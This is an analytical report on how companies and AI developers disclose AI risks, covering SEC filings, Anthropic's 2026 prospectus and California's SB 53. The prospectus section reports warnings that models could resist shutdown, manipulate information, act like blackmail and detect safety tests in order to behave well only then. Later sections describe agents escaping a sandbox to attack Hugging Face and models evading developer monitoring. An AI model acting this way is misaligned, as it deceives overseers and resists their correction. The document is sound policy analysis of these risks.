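A keyword search counts a passing mention of AI the same as several pages of analysis. In its report for 2023, for example, the oil refiner Marathon Petroleum listed "advanced artificial intelligence cyberattacks" after ransomware, phishing and several other threats (Sherman and Lewin, 2025, *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*). The rise from 12% to 83% is therefore good evidence that companies' lawyers now think about AI, but weak evidence that investors know much more about it.

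### Which risks the reports leave out

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied the warnings about AI in 50 company reports for 2024: those of the ten largest technology companies, 20 from a random sample, and the 20 that mentioned AI only as a risk. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences. Most concerned the law, including new regulation, the cost of complying with it, and lawsuits over copyright. Competition came next, including fears of falling behind rivals or spending heavily on AI without a return. Companies wrote less about harm to society, and when they did, they focused mainly on cyber attacks, fraud, privacy and unreliable systems.

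The researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities or about risks from several AI systems interacting. Their breakdown also has no entry for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human values, the category closest to loss of control. The breakdown lists one company under the devaluation of human work, although the study's text reports no disclosures about economic displacement.

Disclosure of catastrophic misuse is harder to assess because the researchers used a standard list of risks that puts cyber attacks in the same category as weapons and mass harm. Of the 50 companies, 27 reported risks in that category, but the study's examples of misuse are cyber attacks and fraud.

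Fifty reports are too few to show that no company discusses advanced AI. Even if the sample had been fully random, finding no such discussion in 50 reports would be consistent with a true proportion of up to about 6%, or about 180 of the roughly 3,000 companies that mentioned AI as a risk. The reports also predate Anthropic's prospectus, which discusses extinction, and the attack on Hugging Face. But they come from the period when AI risk factors were increasing fastest, so the absence of advanced AI from them is still informative.

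The Conference Board's more detailed counts show the same pattern. In 2025, 45 companies warned that a failed AI project could damage their reputation. Only 18 discussed their exposure to cloud providers and other suppliers, which they treated as a cybersecurity problem. Six raised legal questions in a category that includes liability for harm caused by autonomous AI systems.

Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, looked beyond annual reports to the sustainability and AI reports of 50 mostly very large companies, half of them in technology. Of these, 84% covered the risk of breaking technology laws, 32% covered effects on workers, and 6% covered effects on national or global security. Only 20% discussed risks and opportunities from suppliers' use of AI, although a company can usually measure its dependence on suppliers without forecasting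 how AI will develop. These percentages may be too high, because the researchers counted borderline cases as disclosures. They found almost no numerical data in the reports, and no formal disclosure of the risks of specific AI models.

### Why lawyers prefer general warnings

Two reports in the sample show how much the wording can differ. Meta warned that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", a sentence almost any company could publish. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, wrote that the way AI systems turn inputs into outputs lacks transparency, and admitted that neither its manager nor the businesses it invests in "can fully validate this process and its accuracy". This gives investors a specific weakness to ask about, though the fund didn't estimate the loss, give a date or say what it would do.

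A lawyer has good reason to prefer Meta's version. Suppose an AI supplier withdraws a model that a retailer uses to manage its stock, and the retailer's shares fall by 15%. Shareholders who sue will look for a false or misleading statement in its last annual report. If the report warned only that AI tools might become unavailable, the retailer can point out that it disclosed the risk. If the report instead estimated a loss of $40 million a week and the actual loss is $90 million, the shareholders can ask what executives knew when they chose the lower figure. The safe harbour should protect an honest, properly labelled estimate, but the retailer may still have to argue that in court.

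Adding another general warning costs a company very little, while leaving one out could be expensive if the event occurs, so risk factors tend to accumulate. But the penalty Unisys paid shows that it is risky to describe an event as hypothetical after it has happened.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies often attributed harm to customers or outsiders who misuse their models, and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the models. This also keeps their warnings general. An investor who reads that criminals might misuse a model doesn't learn how easily they could do so, though the company's own tests might show this.

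### What the reports reveal about boards

If a board is to approve an AI scenario, someone on it should be able to question the assumptions. Few directors appear to have the background. PR Newswire gives the Conference Board's figures for the expertise that S&P 500 companies attribute to their directors:

| Expertise | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 20% | 51% |
| Cybersecurity | 15% | 27% |
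| AI | 1.5% | 2.7% |

In 2025, only about one director in 37 had disclosed AI expertise. This probably understates what boards know, because a director with a technology background may understand AI well even if the company doesn't list AI expertise separately. Boards can also hire advisers. But the label "technology expertise" is too broad to show whether a director could tell a realistic loss-of-control scenario from a mild one.

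Estimates of how many boards oversee AI vary for the same reasons as counts of AI risk. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, reviewed the proxy statements (documents sent to shareholders before a meeting) of more than 3,000 companies. Only 245 companies, or about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI (Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*). Allison-Hope and her colleagues found that a board or committee discussed AI at 58% of the 50 companies they studied, but those companies were larger, and the researchers also searched other reports. Neither figure shows whether any board discussed a disaster several years away.

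### What the SEC's advisers asked for

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can recommend rules but not make them, considered the state of AI disclosure in December 2025. It cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies regarded AI as a material risk, but only 40% provided AI-related disclosures. Since a risk factor is itself a disclosure, the 40% must refer to something more substantial. According to Mondaq, the committee called current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" and recommended that companies:

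- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence"
- disclose how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does
- report separately, where material, how AI affects their internal operations and their products for consumers

A common definition would make counts easier to compare, although the committee would have let companies write their own definitions. The third recommendation covers matters such as job cuts, research spending and the use of AI to set prices, all of which are effects of AI that a company already uses. A company could comply fully without considering what would happen if a much more capable system caused an accident in 2032.

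The committee wanted the SEC to fit these disclosures into existing parts of Regulation S-K, including Item 303, which governs management's discussion and analysis. In 1998, the SEC made companies use that section of the annual report to describe their worst case for the Year 2000 problem. It could try to require the same for AI through guidance, without writing a new rule, though the committee did not suggest this. Opponents would probably argue that an AI disaster years away is too uncertain to count as a known uncertainty under Item 303.

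Atkins rejected a specific AI disclosure requirement. Mondaq reports that he urged the SEC not to prescribe disclosures for every "new thing" that affects a business, and Sherman and Lewin quote him as saying that investors can rely on the current principles-based rules. Hester Peirce, another commissioner, questioned whether disclosures had to be uniform when companies use AI in such different ways.

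Atkins is right that companies began disclosing AI risks quickly without a dedicated rule. But under existing rules they mostly gave general warnings, while the SEC's specific instructions in 1998 quickly led many companies to describe a worst case. His argument is stronger for AI's ordinary effects on a business, which vary widely, than for severe scenarios, which investors can compare only if companies answer similar questions.

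### Changes to risk factors and reporting frequency

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants to shorten the risk factor sections of company filings. The SEC first recommended risk factors for speculative share offerings in 1964 and required them for offerings in 1982. In 2005, when Atkins was a commissioner, it extended them to annual and quarterly reports, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In February 2026, he argued that companies could focus on their distinctive risks if they did not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026).

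Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes two of Atkins's ideas: a public list of common risks that companies could refer to instead of repeating, and a safe harbour for companies that fail to disclose how publicised events affect them.

The list could remove much of the AI boilerplate and make the remaining warnings easier to find. But it might also include risks such as an AI-driven recession, which threatens every company but would ruin only some. Investors need to know how each company would fare, which a shared list can't show. The safe harbour could have a similar weakness, because a company's dependence on a well-known AI model may not be public even when the model's failure is.

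By late November 2026, the SEC did not appear to have proposed a rule based on either idea. Neither A&O Shearman's survey of the SEC's agenda nor Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026) mentions a proposal to change Item 105. The 13 November proposal that Greenberg Traurig describes would amend the part of Regulation S-K on executive pay.

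Since May 2026, the SEC has been considering a proposal to let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). The new form would still have to include material updates to risk factors (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Regime For Public Companies*, 2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the change as a proposal on 24 November and argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

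Suppose a company with a calendar financial year discovers in September that its main AI supplier is in trouble. Under the current quarterly reporting, it would update its risk factors by mid-November, in its third-quarter report. Under half-yearly reporting, it would already have filed its first-half report in August, so the update could wait until the annual report early the next year, unless another rule required an event report. The delay matters for a fast-moving problem like this, but hardly at all for a scenario five or ten years ahead, which a company would revise about once a year.

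### What enforcement can achieve

The SEC has charged companies with "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do. On 30 October 2026, after technology shares had lost more than $1 trillion in a week, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that his main concern was accurate disclosure. He warned that "enforcement will be present" where companies fell short. The National Law Review (2026) article reporting his remarks advises companies to check their claims about AI spending and future profits, and to explain circular deals, such as a chipmaker investing in an AI developer that then buys its chips.

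These are risks to investors' money over the next few years, and enforcement works well for them because a regulator can compare a company's claims with its records. It is much less useful for distant accidents. The SEC can penalise a company for falsely claiming to have tested a model, but if the company publishes no scenario for a distant accident, the SEC has no claim to check. Without a duty to disclose, stricter enforcement may therefore make companies more careful about what they publish but not persuade them to publish more.

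### The Partnership on AI's draft

In July 2026, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that works with companies, researchers and civil society groups, published a draft guide called *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026). It recommends ten disclosures under four headings that closely follow the climate Task Force's: governance; strategy; the management of impacts, risks and opportunities; and metrics and targets. The guide is voluntary, and its main purpose is to help companies apply standards they may already follow.

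None of the main sustainability standards has a topic devoted to AI, but each leaves room for one:

| Standard | Whose interests decide what is material | Where a company can report on AI |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS S1, the general standard that accompanies the climate standard IFRS S2 | Investors and lenders | As a separate risk or opportunity, or within another topic |
| European Sustainability Reporting Standards | Investors, and people affected by the company | As a topic specific to the company, or within an existing one |
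| Global Reporting Initiative | People affected by the company, and the environment | As a material topic that the company defines |

*Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, Partnership on AI's post launching the draft guide, argues that companies need guidance on existing standards rather than a new standard. This approach makes the guide easier to adopt and could give it legal force indirectly. For example, a European company that already has to report its material risks could use the guide to decide what to report about AI. But the guide also inherits the standards' exceptions. A company can leave out anything it judges immaterial, and one that is not subject to any of these standards can ignore the guide.

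The draft would improve on most current risk-factor disclosures. It suggests that companies disclose their dependence on particular model providers, how much revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI, what would trigger the board's attention, and whether the board approves the results of AI risk assessments. Companies that use the European or Global Reporting Initiative standards would consider harm to outsiders even if their shareholders would lose nothing. This makes the draft more useful for disclosing such harm than the SEC committee's proposal, which is limited largely to what matters to investors.

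The Partnership's draft also comes closest of these proposals to calling for long-horizon scenarios. Under it, companies would describe how AI could affect their revenue, liability, insurance costs and value over the short, medium and long term. But the draft doesn't define "long term" or call for companies to test their strategy against a particular future. A company could answer with a paragraph about possible changes in regulation and never consider losing control of a model. The draft has no equivalent to the disclosure in the climate Task Force's strategy section on how resilient a company would be in different scenarios.

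## Anthropic's share offering: extinction risk in a prospectus

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read 50 annual reports and found none that discussed dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discussed them at length when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its offering is close to a best case for existing law, because the founders say they started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, and Section 11 gives a company strong reasons to warn investors. If even Anthropic left out scenarios and figures, other companies are unlikely to volunteer them.

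### From confidential draft to first trade

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, which let SEC staff review the prospectus before the public saw it. Reuters saw a copy and reported on it on 28 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages covered risk factors and 48 described the business. The version Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October had 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors.

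On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to propose a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to the German market report *Anthropic-IPO*. The company and its banks settled on $83 on 18 November, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, more than any before it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and four other technology companies privately bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares.

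### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic warns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless companies develop and deploy them responsibly (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It says it tries to reduce these risks but cannot assure investors that it will succeed.

Anthropic was more specific about how its own models might misbehave, saying they could resist being shut down, hide or manipulate information, or act in ways "resembling blackmail". It said people could also misuse them for weapons or cyber attacks. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it gave the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that it detected in September 2025 using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 targets. The group broke into a few of them. By describing an attack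 that had already happened, Anthropic avoided the mistake for which Unisys paid a penalty.

Anthropic warned investors that a model may recognise a safety test and change its behaviour, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, the developer would see about five failures instead of 50, and would estimate the rate of dangerous behaviour at 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

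Anthropic may also not discover some of a model's abilities until after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Anthropic acknowledged that it relies on judgment to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could misjudge which abilities to restrict. Users may get around its automatic filters, and its checks on customers vary with how they buy access.

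Anthropic already uses Claude to help develop new models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and add safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi, considers AI that improves AI to be the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The warning is more useful than most because investors can see that using AI to improve AI is the source of both the danger and the growth they are paying for.

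Other warnings concern losses that shareholders could suffer long before any extinction. An accident at another frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Claude played no part. Anthropic may also be unable to insure against lawsuits, because the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

### What Anthropic left out

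The press has quoted the risk factors extensively, but none of the quoted passages contains a probability, a worked scenario or an estimated loss. Item 105 doesn't require any of these.

The September draft also gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. Earlier that month, the company had reported that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, but a quarterly figure would show investors whether safety's share was falling.

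Anthropic was much more precise about its financial commitments. On 30 September it had contracts to pay about $901 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about half due after 2030. Investors therefore have figures for payments in the 2030s but none for an accident in that decade. Contracts specify the payments, while anyone estimating the size of an accident would have to guess.

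But a company can estimate what an interruption would cost without predicting its cause. If a regulator stopped Anthropic from selling its models for six months, the company would lose about $34 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would still have to pay roughly $35 billion if its contracts allowed no relief. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering, so it could probably survive a six-month ban, though it might not survive one lasting several years.

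SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, listed in June 2026. About 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus, or 14%, covered risks, compared with 28% of Anthropic's public filing. Page counts are a crude measure, and SpaceX also had rockets and satellites to cover. Reuters observed in September that few if any companies had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, which is indirect evidence that SpaceX gave no equally prominent warning. If so, two owners of frontier AI models disclosed a similar danger very differently under the same rules.

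### Is a 10% chance of extinction material?

In early September, nearly three weeks before Reuters reported on the draft, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to do so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

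The estimate is Hubinger's own, and he later said the risk from current models was low, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out. A year earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. His figure covered a broader range of outcomes, including the destabilising of society and severe misuse.

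A 10% chance is plainly material when judged by probability times magnitude. It would reduce the value of all profits expected after 2036 by 10%. If those profits made up two thirds of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the loss would be about $100 billion. Anthropic's wording does not indicate a risk of this size, because a statement that AI "could pose" existential risks would be just as true if the chance were one in a million.

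Materiality alone didn't oblige Anthropic to publish such an estimate, but leaving it out could have made other statements misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a company's statement of opinion can mislead investors if it omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. But leaving out one employee's dissent doesn't necessarily make the statement misleading, and the Court gave the example of a junior lawyer whose doubts six senior colleagues did not share.

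Hubinger is a senior alignment researcher. If most of Anthropic's safety researchers agreed with him, a prospectus that implied the danger was slight would be hard to defend. But Anthropic made no such claim in the passages quoted by the press, and investors could read Hubinger's post before buying shares.

The State of AI, a website, argued that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, a current research leader's public statements would contradict its filing. Any lawsuit would have to follow an accident short of extinction. Shareholders might then rely more on Hubinger's remark about the missing plan than on his 10% estimate, because the remark describes the present state of Anthropic's research, which a court can check. Anthropic could reply that it had warned shareholders that AI might advance faster than its safeguards.

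The chance of extinction is also of limited use to an investor choosing between shares, because extinction would make them all worthless. The chance of an accident that Anthropic's rivals would survive would be more useful. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). He thought the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing.

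### Understatement, marketing or legal protection

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". In his view, the company mentioned extinction only briefly and impersonally, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. He suspects it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

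His complaint about impersonal wording is fair. Anthropic attributed existential risk to advanced AI systems in general, and mentioned its own models mainly when describing lesser harms. A reader could conclude that only other companies' systems might cause extinction. Anthropic also warned that its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, but investors would learn more if it said which test results would cause a delay.

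CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley instead accused Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help his business. He replied that people could already verify some of his claims, while others would depend on the future. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* reports that President Trump has called the developers' fears "a hoax" and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called them a "distraction".

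The warnings make some commercial sense. A technology that could threaten humanity sounds powerful, and Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. But marketing is a poor explanation for the passages on testing, because admitting that a developer can't fully check whether its model is safe would attract few customers.

The desire for legal protection better explains the length and form of the risk factors. The safe harbour didn't cover Anthropic's offering, so detailed warnings were among the company's best defences against later lawsuits. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks before they go public.

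Before the draft became public, Semafor joked in *How do you price the end of the world?* that lawyers would offer "no guarantee" that a developer's products would not end civilisation. Anthropic's phrase was "no assurance". Lawyers can use that wording for any danger, however likely, and it neither proves nor disproves that the people behind it are sincere.

### What the share price can and cannot show

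If the warnings alarmed investors, one might expect to see it in Anthropic's value, which changed a great deal between September and December.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–30 September | Press reports on the draft | None yet | $2 trillion (hoped for) |
| Late October | Public filing | None yet | $1.5–2 trillion (expected) |
| 10 November | Proposed price range | $70–78 | $1.3–1.4 trillion |
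| 18 November | Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| 24 November | First close below the offer price | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion |
| 25 November | Lowest trade | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion |

The values from 10 November onwards are scaled from the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price. That valuation includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees with options. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a lower value for 3 December, about $1.63 trillion, which appears to count only issued shares. The last close in the table comes from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*.

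Anthropic's expected valuation fell by about a quarter between late September and the pricing of its shares. The risk factors are unlikely to have caused the fall, because the press reported the extinction warning at the same time as the $2 trillion figure. That higher figure was also a hoped-for valuation, and nobody could yet buy shares at that price.

Other news also gave investors reasons to lower their estimates. Technology shares were falling, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue disappointed some observers even though it was 45% higher than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's expected value in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4% on that news. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had to buy extra computing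 power at short notice.

The first-day rise shows even less about the warnings, because investors who paid $83 and those who paid $111.50 the next morning had the same 93 pages of risk factors. Newly listed shares often jump because banks set a price low enough to sell the whole offering, and many investors who want shares have to buy them in the market afterwards.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* links the fall in Anthropic's shares to a wider drop in technology shares and rising interest rates. Investors also worried about sales by insiders. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the underwriters. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in four trading days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already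 Unraveling*. SpaceX, whose prospectus had far fewer pages on risk, took 22 trading days, and Facebook took two in 2012.

The shares then gained 48% in six trading days, during which the investment bank Baird recommended them with a price target of $125. After the close on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its Nasdaq-100 index, and the price reached $125 in overnight trading, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*. Neither the recommendation nor the index announcement changed the risk factors.

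An event study of Anthropic's shares is impossible because they were not yet listed when its warnings came out. Researchers could instead look at prediction markets, Anthropic's bonds or the shares of its large investors, such as Amazon. But the draft and the public filing also revealed Anthropic's revenue, losses and spending plans, so researchers could not attribute a change in those prices to the warnings alone. They will have a better opportunity if the company files an event report about a dangerous model on a day when it publishes nothing else.

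### Who could act on the warnings

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate control of the company from a claim on its profits.

| Class | Holder | Main voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
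| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use the single Class F share, so any four of them can decide a general shareholder vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A buyers cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote". The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, compared with about 1.1 billion sold in the offering.

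Founder control can last for decades. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, it starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, is meant to keep the company from focusing only on profit. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who could, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and argues that the founders and employees together could overrule it. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official,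 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Public shareholders alarmed by the warnings can sell, and if enough do, the lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. But the company has just raised about $120 billion, so it won't depend on investors' goodwill for some time. Investors had more influence before the offering, when Anthropic still needed their money and they could have asked for scenarios as a condition of buying.

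Shareholders can also sue if the prospectus proves materially false, or if directors breach their legal duty to monitor serious risks. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Delaware law lets shareholders with as little as $2 million of a listed company's shares sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. Judges usually accept the directors' decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, so a scenario would mainly be useful as evidence of what the directors knew.

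Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will have to buy Anthropic's shares when it joins the index on 21 December, whatever they think of the risk factors. These funds lose money when one company they own harms the others, but they can't sell its shares without deviating from the index, and they can't outvote the founders. They could take their concerns to the trustees, who can replace most of the board without regard to the share price.

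## Safety reports required of frontier AI developers

Since 1 January 2026, a California law usually called SB 53 has required safety reports from frontier AI developers, whether or not they have shareholders. Anthropic decided for itself how much to tell investors about catastrophic risk in its prospectus, but the law gives it less choice about what to tell the public.

### Whom SB 53 covers, and which catastrophes count

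SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A bank that only runs its business on another company's model has no duties under the law, however much it would lose if the model failed.

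The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
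- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers loss of control and some catastrophic misuse. It generally excludes cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help, and it also excludes sudden economic displacement, which does not arise from a single incident of this kind.

SB 53 states that a loss in the value of shares is not property damage. An AI accident that reduced the stock market's value by $500 billion but injured nobody and damaged no property would therefore not count as a catastrophe. Securities law has the opposite gap, because an accident can kill many people without being material to a large company's shareholders.

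### What the public sees and what only officials see

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests models, adds safeguards and decides whether to release them | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report: a model's uses and restrictions, the results of catastrophic risk assessments, and the role of outside evaluators | When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model | The public |
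| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

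SB 53 requires each developer to comply with a safety framework that it writes itself. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can relax a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons. Investors can at least compare one version of a framework with the next. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

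Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The confidential summaries would probably interest investors more than the public reports, because a developer often uses a powerful model internally before selling it. Legislators removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure late in the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries or to incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will combine the figures and remove the names. An investor might learn that developers had reported six incidents, but not how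 many Anthropic was responsible for.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who assess or manage critical safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers within the company. Developers must share those reports, and their responses, with their officers and directors every quarter. The law does not require directors to approve the framework or read the risk assessments.

### What an investor could learn from a system card

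A system card describes how a developer tested a model and what safeguards it added, and can serve as a transparency report under SB 53. OpenAI published one in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety rules. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the extra safeguards because it could not rule it out.

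A typical annual report would warn that criminals might misuse AI. An investor who reads the system card and the framework together can learn how close the developer thinks a particular product is to a stated danger level, and what happens when it gets there. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development at the next level, Critical. Test results can therefore delay sales or, at the Critical level, interrupt research.

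The investor still has to work out the cost of a delay, because the system card gives neither the model's expected revenue nor the expected delay. For example, if a new model would bring in $1 billion a month and its safeguards took three months longer than planned, the developer would receive $3 billion of revenue late or lose it to competitors.

The card also led to the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required further safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The company told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law.

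Five months later, agents running on newer OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The February dispute had shown investors that OpenAI's choice of safeguards depended on its judgment of how independently a model could act, though the dispute did not predict the attack.

### Can investors sue over a false safety report?

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

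Investors cannot use SB 53 itself to recover their losses, because the law gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million.

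Rule 10b-5 is more useful to investors because it also covers statements outside SEC filings, such as the website claim in the SolarWinds case. If a developer knowingly published false test results in a system card, people who then bought its shares could sue. They would have to prove that the developer had a guilty state of mind and that the falsehood was material and caused their loss. The stricter liability under Section 11 would apply only if the false statement was part of the filing for a share offering.

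A developer that carelessly publishes a wrong test result could therefore violate SB 53 without being liable to investors. The threat of lawsuits also gives it a reason to publish little more than the required summaries.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and two of those require death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

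KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests of whether a model would deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. A stronger argument for the officials' view is that breaking out of a test environment is not in itself deception. Either way, the law requires few reports of near misses. The Assembly committee's summary shows that legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

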